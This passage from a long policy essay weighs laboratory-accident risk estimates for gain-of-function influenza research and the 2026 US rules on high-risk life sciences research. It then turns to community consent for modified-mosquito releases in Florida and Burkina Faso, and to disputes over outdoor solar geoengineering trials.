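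Lipsitch and Inglesby also used accident data from a US government institute that counts hours worked. Its staff had three infections in 634,500 hours at level 3, or about one per hundred years of full-time work. This rate gives about 8,000 to 10 million expected deaths for each year that one person works with such a virus.

They said their figures might be too high because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The figures might also be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which dilutes the accident rate, and because countries with weaker rules might take up the work.

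### Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years

Fouchier objected that these accident data ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. His staff handled the virus through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets and worked in pairs with the animals. The staff had been vaccinated against H5N1, and after any possible exposure they took antiviral drugs and went into quarantine.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same American record but pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus. About 10,000 people a year had access to the laboratories, or 70,000 person-years over the seven years, so he put the risk below one in 70,000 per person per year. He divided this by ten for better containment and training, then reduced it by 65 percent for vaccination and by a further 80 percent for antiviral drugs. He concluded that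 a laboratory with ten staff would have an infection less than once in a million years.

He then divided the 5 to 60 percent chance of onward spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated staff would give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would leave them almost nobody to infect, and by two because the virus was adapted to ferrets. By this estimate, a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. This figure refers to a single infection passed on from a single laboratory, although a passage in Selgelid's paper presents it as the interval between pandemics.

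For a laboratory of ten people, Fouchier's figures are about 40 million times lower than those of Lipsitch and Inglesby. The table breaks down this gap, and its last column gives the objections from *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015).

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only virus infections, per person with access | about 14 | No evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents, and some people with access spend little time inside |
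| Better containment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | Many workers in the accident record were already vaccinated, and some flu strains have no licensed vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The accident record already reflects prompt treatment, and a new strain might resist the drugs |
| Less virus from infected staff | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if someone notices the infection in time |
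| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and quarantine also depends on noticing |
| Weaker spread between people | 2 | Nobody has shown this |

Quarantine and the reduction in virus from infected staff together account for a factor of 10,000, and both work only if somebody notices the exposure. Investigators could not find a direct cause for most past laboratory infections, which suggests that exposures often go unnoticed. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they thought it was harmless, so the gloves and cabinets in the original laboratory could not protect people in the next one.

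Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years seems too optimistic to rely on, although he was right that a well-run laboratory should be safer than the average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby also applied Ord's point about colliders, that when a calculated risk is this small, the chance that the calculation is wrong matters more.

### Why the data could not settle it

The public records didn't separate level 3 laboratories from the others, so nobody outside the government could work out a proper accident rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby also explained that if an accident hasn't happened in some number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the absence of virus infections would be compatible with a risk as high as 0.15 percent, close to the 0.2 percent that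 Fouchier rejected.

The record also provided little evidence about onward spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a 2013 simulation study, mentions 11 infections across all safety levels in the American reports, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. This is reassuring about the pathogens involved, but flu was not among them. Laboratories also under-report infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed accidental virus infections linked to high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan.

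Some people think a laboratory accident caused the Russian flu epidemic of 1977. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened and that laboratories at the time had little containment.

The largest gap was in knowledge of how much particular precautions reduce risk. Fouchier acknowledged that exact figures did not exist and offered his factor of ten as an assumption. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (Fouchier 2015), he called the adjustment for safety measures "the key challenge in this debate". Klotz (2015), the critic he was answering, thought it highly unlikely that all of the roughly 30 laboratories involved were as careful as Fouchier's, and a government deciding what to fund has to consider all of them.

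### The assessments of 2016

The US government commissioned a fuller assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Gryphon estimated that accidents in this research in the United States had a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years. Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious a danger as accidents.

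Gryphon's range covers the whole country's research, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's covers a single laboratory, so Gryphon was less pessimistic than they were. But it was far more pessimistic than Fouchier, whose estimate was in the billions of years. Gryphon also estimated that an escaped natural flu strain could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying the two ranges gives between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year from accidents, and a modified strain could be worse.

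Gryphon gave the government an estimate of how many people the research might kill, but it did not quantify the benefits, including how many lives the research might save. Its managing director, Rocco Casagrande, told the advisory board in 2015 that the data were too poor.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also commissioned an ethical analysis from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. He argued that even perfect estimates of the risks and benefits would not be enough to decide whether the research is acceptable. In his invented example, without the research there is a 10 percent chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million deaths. The research might produce better treatments but also adds some chance of an accident or attack, and the expected toll with it falls to 9.66 million.

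A government that minimises expected deaths would go ahead with the research in the example. But the research also creates a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people, and someone who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would refuse. Selgelid did not think that either attitude to risk was simply correct. He suggested that policy in a democracy should reflect how much risk the public wants to take, which research on viruses can't determine.

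Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* offers eight principles for judging a study: the importance of the question, the balance of benefit and risk, whether the researchers have minimised the risks, whether the risks are manageable, justice, democracy, evidence and international acceptance. A study can do better or worse on each, and Selgelid deliberately set no pass mark. This suits a subject where reasonable people weigh the considerations differently, but it gives a funding agency little help in refusing a popular project.

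### From a funding pause to an executive order

The White House announced a pause in funding in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, possibly including about 18 NIH projects. The government also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop such experiments voluntarily.

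In 2017 the government ended the pause. New guidance allowed agencies to fund work on enhanced pandemic pathogens after a special review within the department funding the work. A 2024 policy combined this review with older rules on "dual-use" research, meaning work that others could misuse. Funding agencies were still left to judge research they wanted to support.

President Trump replaced this approach in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. The Covid-19 pandemic had increased concern about such research, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, although others think the evidence points to animals. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on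 tuberculosis.

### The July 2026 policy

The new rules, set out in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. They cover any biological agent that can cause harm, not just a list of known pathogens. The policy names seven outcomes of concern:

1. making an agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
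3. making an agent resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reviving an extinct or eradicated agent

The first category includes "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear that natural defences would not work against them.

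Research counts as dangerous if it could have serious consequences for society and it aims at one of these outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it. The policy bars federal agencies from funding such research. An experiment that only might lead to one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research if experts think the chance is more than trivial, and agencies may fund it after an outside review. The policy also bans federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern" or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern, and it requires other foreign laboratories to match American safety standards.

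Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. If it might, they and a review panel at their institution assess its risks and benefits and explain how they will keep it from becoming dangerous research. The funding agency then sends the proposal to a single independent national panel, which should respond within 90 days, or 30 if the case is urgent. The national panel advises the agency, which makes the final decision.

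The new panel consists of officials and specialists in fields from microbiology and ethics to law enforcement. It doesn't include the patient representatives that Shah and colleagues wanted in their national review group. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the panel must disclose their names. The panel is independent of the scientists whose work it reviews, but not of the government, because the funding agencies set it up.

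The panel may randomly audit up to 25 percent of the statements in which scientists deny that their work is dangerous. Each year it must publish a report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security or reveal business secrets. A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

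The government can enforce this policy only through its grants and contracts. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must also report its privately funded work of this kind, but the policy does not ban that work. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. Who paid for the experiment makes no difference to a person who catches an escaped virus. The Common Rule on human subjects has a similar gap in its coverage of privately funded research.

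The ban also leaves out purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Leaving out this research is defensible when the concern is accidents, because a design can't infect anyone, but someone else could build it. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence.

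### Who speaks for the people exposed

Each institution's review panel needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but doesn't require it. An institution can therefore assess an experiment that endangers the surrounding city without hearing from any residents except its own staff.

A separate NIH proposal involves the public slightly more. In August 2026, NIH published a draft biosafety policy that would strengthen the committees overseeing laboratory safety at each institution. NIH held six regional listening sessions beforehand and invited comments on the draft until 19 October (NIH, 2026). Residents could at least find out whom to ask, because institutions would have to post a current list of committee members on their websites, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules.

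Local members would still represent very few of the people at risk. About 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States, so if a pandemic killed people at the same rate everywhere, about 96 percent of the dead would be in other countries. In practice, people in poor countries would probably do worse than average. The bioethicist Alta Charo has pointed out that the benefits of this research, by contrast, go disproportionately to people with good health care.

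Foreign governments have no seat on the American panel and no right to object to an experiment. The policy mentions them mainly as sources of danger, though it also encourages all countries to stop this research. Selgelid's international principle would have called for the United States to do more, including consulting and negotiating with other countries.

This lack of a voice matters less when the panel rejects a project, since nobody needs permission to refrain from endangering people. It matters more when the panel approves one, or when a ban prevents research that other countries wanted. Americans are in the same position with laboratories abroad. The US government had some influence over the Rotterdam experiments because it helped pay for them, but it has no such influence over work that another government funds.

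### Whether the ban makes the next pandemic worse

Opponents of a ban argue that nature is the greater threat. Fouchier noted that flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is roughly a 3 percent chance a year, and thought the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Whether he is right depends on which estimate of laboratory risk is correct. If 30 laboratories each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, their combined chance of causing a pandemic would be 0.3 to 3.6 percent a year. Gryphon's figures for the United States clearly support Fouchier.

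A large natural risk could justify the research only if the research reduces that risk. Defenders say that the 2011 experiments proved H5N1 could spread between mammals, and that no safer method could have proved it. CDC experts later used mutations identified in such studies to judge which wild viruses were most threatening, and sent teams to Cambodia partly on that basis.

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knows whether these judgments were better than the alternatives. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign. In a 2014 comment to the advisory board, Steven Salzberg, who co-founded a large project to sequence flu viruses, called the claimed benefits "nonsense". In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani argued that safer research would do more for surveillance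 and vaccines.

Uncertainty about whether ferret results apply to people is a problem for both critics and defenders of the research. If a virus that spreads between ferrets would probably not spread between people, the experiments are less dangerous but also reveal less about human pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that one in four of the new strains was dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high, and health officials who relied on the results would pursue the wrong virus three times out of four. Defenders reply that anyone who doubts the benefits because ferrets aren't people should also doubt the risks.

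For experiments like those of 2011, the critics seem to have the better case, since the promised benefits are uncertain and the possible harm is enormous. But the 2026 policy reaches much further. About half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so a laboratory accident is unlikely to cause a global disaster. The order also halted some research on antibodies. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters that the policy would discourage research on infectious disease in general. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter oversight, worried that its vague wording could make it either too loose or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports the same worry among others who favour tighter regulation.

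The U.S. government considers some experiments too dangerous to run, whatever researchers might learn from them. Bhattacharya (2026), writing as director of NIH in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, said that the policy was the first to ban dangerous gain-of-function research outright and that such work could "significantly endanger American lives". The policy doesn't prohibit the development of vaccines and other essential medical products, and allows a faster review in a health emergency. A clear ban would also spare officials from approving projects whose risk they can't estimate.

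But the ban isn't that clear, because a footnote to the definition of dangerous research requires reviewers to weigh its possible contribution to medicine against its possible harm, the comparison a ban was supposed to avoid. The policy gives no figure for an acceptable chance of a pandemic or an acceptable number of expected deaths, and its new review panel has to write its own criteria. The panel was due by mid-October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by mid-November, though another passage gives them until January. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, requires the suspended projects to wait for both.

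## Modified mosquitoes and permission from a community

Researchers who release genetically modified mosquitoes often ask the people nearby for permission first, which nobody did before the bomb tests. They usually release males, which don't bite, to mate with wild females. Depending on the modification, the eggs don't hatch, the offspring die young, or nearly all the offspring are male. This should shrink the wild population and reduce the disease it spreads. A resident who objects can't keep the mosquitoes out of one garden, so a release affects either everyone in the area or nobody.

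The effects of such a release fade after it stops. A gene drive, an inherited change that spreads through a wild population, could last much longer. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but with a gene drive nearly all of them inherit it. If 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a population carried a perfect drive that did the insects no harm, that share would roughly double in each of the first few generations and reach about 72 percent after seven. Meghani and Kuzma (2017) note that an engineered gene could spread through a large population of fast-breeding animals within a season. It could also cross any border that the mosquitoes cross.

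### The vote in the Florida Keys

The British company Oxitec engineered a strain of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue and Zika, to pass a fatal gene to its offspring. In August 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a trial in Key Haven, a small community in the Florida Keys. Key Haven was a good test site because seawater and a highway isolate its mosquitoes.

Many residents objected, and some put up "No Consent" signs. *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* (Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues, 2017) reports that almost 170,000 people signed a petition against the release. That is about four times as many as later voted on the trial in the whole county, so most of the signatures must have come from elsewhere.

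The local mosquito control district responded by putting two non-binding questions on the ballot of 8 November 2016. It asked Key Haven voters whether they favoured the district "conducting an effectiveness trial in Key Haven using genetically modified mosquitoes" (ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*). It asked voters across Monroe County, which includes Key Haven, a similar question about the county. In Key Haven 65 percent voted no, while 58 percent of the county's voters said yes (CIDRAP's *Florida split over genetically modified mosquitoes*).

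Most members of the district's board had said they would respect the will of the voters, the Cayman Compass reported, but the county had voted for the trial and Key Haven against it. The chairman, Phil Goodman, was pleased with the county result. He told KFF Health News that Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, and he expected the board to go ahead at another site in the county. The board voted three to two to approve a contract with Oxitec (Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*). Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes in the Keys in 2021, though not in Key Haven.

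The two results conflict less than they seem. Someone can favour a trial in the county but not want it next door, and most yes voters lived outside Key Haven. Moving the trial respected both votes but passed the problem to another neighbourhood. If every neighbourhood refused to host the trial, as Key Haven did, it could not go ahead despite the county's approval. In 2020, Kofler and Taitingfong still complained in *Advances in genetic engineering test democracy's capacity for good decision-making* that nobody had adequately sought local people's views.

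### How Target Malaria asked a village

Target Malaria is a non-profit research consortium, supported by the Gates Foundation, that hopes to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. In Burkina Faso, where malaria was killing about 14,000 people a year, it planned to release sterile males first, then males that father almost only sons, and finally mosquitoes carrying a gene drive. It chose the village of Bana, with about 759 inhabitants, for the first stage.

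*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) is an account by project members of how they asked the village of Bana for permission. They first studied who held authority there, through 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions. They worked with the villagers to write a glossary for ideas that had no word in the local language, and explained the plan with pictures and a play. They also discussed at length how to record a decision, because the villagers valued the spoken word and the researchers needed something in writing.

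The researchers drew up a list of representatives, checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and submitted it to a meeting of the whole village. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed an agreement on Bana's behalf. Before the release, the researchers asked the representatives to confirm the agreement.

The team also surveyed the village's households in early 2019, usually by interviewing the head. Of 148 people, 143 agreed to the research. But 50 of the 126 people asked to describe the release could not, though they knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. At least 45 of those 50 therefore agreed to the research without being able to describe the release. A more serious weakness is that the project's own researchers asked the questions face to face, whereas Key Haven's voters had a secret ballot. People may find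 it hard to refuse researchers who have spent years in their village.

In July 2019 Target Malaria released about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes, along with 8,500 unmodified ones, to see how long they lived and how far they flew. It had told villagers that the release would not reduce malaria. Critics were not convinced that the village had been free to refuse. Before the release, Moloo (2018) wrote that it was "far from clear" that the project had the villages' free, prior and informed consent.

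An internal audit in 2017 had found good understanding in Bana, but also gaps in the project's analysis of how power relations might affect the decision. Two of the three auditors came from Target Malaria. Pare Toe and colleagues acknowledge that the audit could not guarantee that the village's decision met ethical standards, which they regard as a job for the research ethics committee. But the committee did not publish its findings before the release.

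### The government's halt in 2025

For the second stage, Target Malaria obtained a biosafety permit, an environmental permit and ethical approval from the national authorities in July 2025. It says the villages also agreed. On 11 August it released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan.

A week later, police raided the research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso that ran the work. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that they sealed the laboratories and searched the staff for mosquitoes in their pockets. On 22 August the research ministry ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. The agency that had issued the biosafety permit six weeks earlier works under the same ministry. Scientists killed the mosquitoes left in the laboratory, and the government sent a team to spray Souroukoudingan with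 insecticide.

Patinvoh's *Burkina* (2025) notes that the ministry's announcement gave no reasons, although Kupferschmidt reports that the government cited a lack of public support. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had criticised the release. T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) blames a disinformation campaign coordinated by Russia, along with local activists and anti-Western feeling. False stories may well have swayed people, but that would not mean everyone who opposed the project was misinformed.

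The halt also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes (Nakkazi, 2025, *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research*).

### The case for community authorisation

Kolopack and colleagues argue that living near a release does not make someone a research subject. The definition they use covers people who receive an intervention, people whose surroundings researchers manipulate to affect them directly, and people from whom researchers collect data. Residents don't fall into the first two groups, because male mosquitoes don't bite and are released to affect other mosquitoes. By their account, residents become subjects only if researchers take their blood or medical data, give them a questionnaire, or enter their property and record its location for the study. Even then, an ethics board can sometimes waive consent.

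This fits Bana, where villagers could refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes in their homes but had no individual right to refuse the release. It fits less well with a later trial designed to reduce malaria, because the researchers would be changing people's surroundings to affect their health, which sounds much like the definition's second category. Kolopack and colleagues would require consent for the blood tests in such a trial, but individual villagers still couldn't refuse the release.

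Since individual consent doesn't apply, ethicists have looked for a replacement. World Health Organization guidance calls for "community authorisation", collective consent from the people who live where an experiment takes place. Neuhaus (2018), in *Community engagement and field trials of genetically modified insects and animals*, argues that consent from nearby residents is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the decision should be collective rather than made by scientists, companies and officials alone. Neuhaus proposes community advisory boards, together with forums in which residents hear each other's arguments before deciding. No single resident could veto an experiment, but even those whose wishes were overridden would have had a say in what happens "in their backyards, to their pets, and on their children's playgrounds".

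### Steel's reply

In July 2026 Steel argued that researchers usually have this permission already. In Steel's view, communities have a right to decide what happens where they live, but in a democracy they exercise it by electing governments that make laws, so researchers who obey those laws have the community's permission. Researchers may still have good reasons to consult residents, because consultation can improve a study and show respect, but they can weigh those benefits against cost and delay, which they could not do if consent were required.

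Real democracies represent some groups badly, and Steel accepts that a state can treat a community so badly that the state cannot give permission on the community's behalf. But he wants to keep this exception narrow. If ordinary political inequality cancelled a state's authority over research, it would also cancel the state's authority over taxes, traffic and food safety.

Where a state has no such authority, Steel compares the community to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors should wait if the patient may soon wake up and the choice depends heavily on personal values, but go ahead if delay is dangerous and almost anyone would want the treatment. Likewise, researchers in an illegitimate state should sometimes set up a process that can give real collective permission, and sometimes proceed without one. Steel's example of research that could proceed without such a process is a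 study of roof coatings that keep houses cool. One such study is in Burkina Faso.

### Applying both views to Florida and Burkina Faso

Steel's view fits the Florida case well. A federal agency had approved the trial, and the mosquito board was elected. Three of its five seats were on the same ballot as the mosquito questions, and one member lost his seat after 20 years (WLRN, 2016). Residents who disliked the board's decision could vote against its members at the next election. On Steel's view, the board didn't need to ask Key Haven. But once most of its members had promised to respect the vote, ignoring it would have been a breach of trust, even if legal.

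Neuhaus considered the vote a poor substitute for deliberation. People can vote without hearing anyone else's reasons. Goodman's complaint about bad information is a stronger argument for holding a forum before the vote than for discounting the result. Doctors have to respect a patient's refusal even if they think the patient has misunderstood the risks. Officials are not really asking for permission if they discount a no but accept an equally ill-informed yes.

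Steel's view has different implications for the two releases in Burkina Faso. The country had an elected government when the regulator approved the Bana release in 2018, so the permit was probably enough without the four signatures. Soldiers seized power in 2022. If the new government couldn't speak for the villagers, neither its permits in July 2025 nor its ban in August represented their decision. The villages' own agreement would then matter most, though the researchers still had to obey the police.

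Steel's comparison with an unconscious patient does little to justify going ahead without such an agreement. The 2025 release was not going to protect anyone from malaria, although a long delay to the whole programme could lead to many deaths. People also disagree about modified insects because their values differ, which is much less true of cool roofs.

This is a practical argument for asking communities even where Steel thinks it unnecessary. Target Malaria began work in Burkina Faso in 2012, and nobody running a project that long can know what kind of government the country will end up with. But asking does not protect a project from being stopped. Steel describes two HIV prevention trials, in Cambodia and Cameroon, that the authorities cancelled amid rumours and protests in the early 2000s, although both teams had consulted local people.

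### Where the community ends

*The boundary problem* (De Graeff, Pirson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes geographical, affected, cultural and political communities, and argues that the right boundary depends on why researchers are consulting people. If the purpose is to protect those at risk, Key Haven had the strongest claim to decide, but if it is to let citizens control public policy, the county's voters did, since they elect the board. The timing also matters, because officials who choose the boundary after the votes are counted can pick the one that gives the result they want.

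Steel doubts that any boundary smaller than the state is natural. A trial that affects some people in a village also affects people in the next village, and some of their interests favour the research. If Bana had refused, it might have delayed a malaria treatment needed by people all over Africa, who would have had no vote in Bana.

A gene drive makes this problem much worse, because four signatories who can speak for 759 people can't speak for everyone within the range of a mosquito species. Experts at a 2021 workshop that Target Malaria helped to organise suggested one form of agreement for villages where researchers release the mosquitoes and a looser one, perhaps through local authorities, for the surrounding area that researchers monitor (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021, *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*). They acknowledged that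 the relevant communities might change as the drive spread.

Steel's answer also applies only within a single country. A democratic government can give permission for its own citizens, but it has no authority to accept a gene drive on behalf of a neighbouring country. Neighbouring governments would have to agree as well, and some of them may not be legitimate in Steel's sense. Experiments that could affect the whole world raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

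### When the answer changes

Unlike a research subject, a resident of Bana could not withdraw from the release. The village could have changed its mind beforehand, and the project's request for confirmation gave its representatives a chance to do so. After a release without a gene drive, a community can refuse further releases and wait for the modified insects to die out. Burkina Faso's government sprayed instead of waiting, which shows that a state can also try to reverse its permission.

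The government withdrew its permission in 2025. It is unclear whether Souroukoudingan also changed its mind, but nothing in Target Malaria's account suggests that it did. Resnik (2019), in *Two unresolved issues in community engagement for field trials*, had identified conflict between a local community and the wider public as a problem that ethicists had not settled. In Florida the wider public wanted the trial but the neighbours didn't. In Burkina Faso, if the government was right about public opinion, the neighbours accepted the trial and the wider public opposed it. A rule that the neighbours always decide would therefore have stopped the trial in Key Haven and allowed the one in Souroukoudingan, the opposite of what would have happened if the wider public decided.

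Neuhaus notes that a gene drive could change a species irreversibly, so a community that agreed to a release might be unable to withdraw later. It would also be deciding for its neighbours and for people not yet born. These are reasons to require broader agreement before the first gene-drive release than Target Malaria needed for sterile males, and to get it while refusal can still prevent the exposure.

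## Outdoor trials of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering at full scale would affect every country at once, whereas a gene drive could spread into neighbouring countries. The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw roughly 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. According to the German broadcaster DW, the gas formed tiny droplets that reflected sunlight, and the world cooled by 0.5°C for a few years. Aircraft could spray similar particles. A second method, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean so that they reflect more light.

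Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, writes that scientists understand its likely effect on global temperature reasonably well but are unsure about its regional effects on rainfall, monsoons and ecosystems. Some places might get relief while others face new dangers. Nobody has tried solar geoengineering at anything close to full scale, and the disputes so far have been about outdoor trials, most of them tiny.

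### How large a trial has to be to affect anyone

In *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026) describe 14 experiments that scientists might plausibly want to run. They find the usual division into "small" and "large" too crude, so they sort the experiments into three phases. Researchers could run near-phase experiments with existing technology under existing rules. Intermediate-phase experiments are also technically possible but would probably cross a regulatory threshold. Distant-phase experiments would need a comprehensive review and new forms of governance.

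The phases roughly match three physical scales: trials too small to affect anyone, regional trials, and tests large enough to change the climate. The match is only rough because the boundaries between phases depend on what the law can handle rather than on a fixed tonnage.

Reflective, an organisation that promotes research on stratospheric aerosols, explains its research plan in *Methodology*. The first outdoor experiment would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide per flight and follow the plume for days or weeks. The second would release about 25,000 tonnes in a season, perhaps for several years, to learn how the particles grow and spread. In the last phase, researchers would deliberately cool the planet and monitor the effects. In the climate models Reflective uses, releasing a million tonnes a year cools the world by between 0.07 and 0.17°C. On those figures, the second experiment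 would cool it by at most 0.004°C, even if researchers repeated it every year.

Cloud brightening works over smaller areas. Sarah Doherty of the University of Washington and three co-authors divide possible trials into six stages. In the first, researchers would track sea salt for a few hundred metres, and in the last they would run several plumes over an area 100 kilometres square. SilverLining, a non-profit that supports this work, says in its summary *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research* that even the last stage should have no measurable effect on regional weather.

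A regional trial could meet a limit on measurable effects and still shift rainfall slightly, because weather varies too much for anyone to detect the change. If a farmer's crops failed in the month of the trial, neither the farmer nor the researchers could show whether the trial was to blame. In *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, Blackstock and colleagues (2009) thought that experiments at regional scale or above would inevitably carry some risk of unwanted effects on the climate. They added that researchers would not necessarily learn proportionately more from a bigger experiment, since natural variation can hide the result.

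To study how solar geoengineering affects the climate, researchers have to make the effect large enough to distinguish from natural variation. In *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer put the amount of material needed at roughly tens to hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, and warn that such a test could change rainfall and seriously harm millions of people. As with HIV remission trials, the most informative experiment is also the most dangerous to outsiders. Reflective's second experiment would fall at the bottom of their range, although its effect on global temperature would probably be too small to detect.

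### Three trials that stopped

In 2012 British researchers on a project called SPICE planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high and spray it into the air. They wanted to find out whether a much longer hose could carry particles to the stratosphere. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, led the opposition with support from Friends of the Earth. But according to *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, a survey by the solar geoengineering website SRM360, the trial ended because two of the researchers turned out to hold a patent on related technology.

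Harvard researchers proposed an experiment called SCoPEx in 2014. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, into the stratosphere, then travel back through the plume to measure changes in the air. A typical plane flight emits more material. Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019, when the project was already well under way.

In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon platform at Kiruna in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami organisations, wrote to the committee to complain that nobody had consulted the Saami. It also warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and weaken efforts to cut emissions. Talati, who sat on the committee, writes that the researchers called off the test because of Saami opposition and the committee's advice,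 but SRM360 reports that the Swedish government cancelled it. The researchers considered moving to the United States but ended the project in March 2024.

A month later, a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. The team planned to use less than 100 tons a year. The organisers had checked that the project complied with the law but set up no formal process for consulting residents, and local officials learned its full scope only after it had started. Residents raised concerns about public health, and the city council stopped the project in June. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) quotes one person at the council meeting who said the organisers "went to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny". Talati reports that independent studies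 found no harm to health or the environment.

### ARIA's conditions and Stardust's investors

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an independent government agency, now runs the largest public programme. In May 2025 it announced 21 projects worth about £57 million in total. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* gives the number of projects as 26, running from 2026 to 2029. Five of the projects announced in 2025 include outdoor experiments, which SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments* describes.

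| Project | What would happen outdoors |
|---|---|
| Re-Thickening Arctic Sea Ice | Researchers pump seawater onto a small patch of ice to see whether it thickens |
| REFLECT | They test seawater sprayers and follow the plume |
| BrightSpark | A small drone releases electric charge into fog |
| Marine Cloud Brightening in a Complex World | Two or three ships spray seawater over parts of the Great Barrier Reef, in areas up to 10 km by 10 km |
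| Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection | A balloon carries mineral dust to 15–22 km in a box and brings it all back |

For a trial to go ahead, ARIA requires researchers to publish an environmental impact assessment and engage with people near the site. They may not release toxic materials, and any effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. These conditions are close to the Zika panel's near-zero standard, but add a time limit. They would be hard to reconcile with Reflective's first experiment, in which researchers would follow sulphur dioxide through the stratosphere for days or weeks.

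In March 2025 the climate scientists Michael Mann and Raymond Pierrehumbert criticised ARIA for funding the research at all. SRM360 quotes them as warning of "extreme danger" in starting field trials without national or international governance in place.

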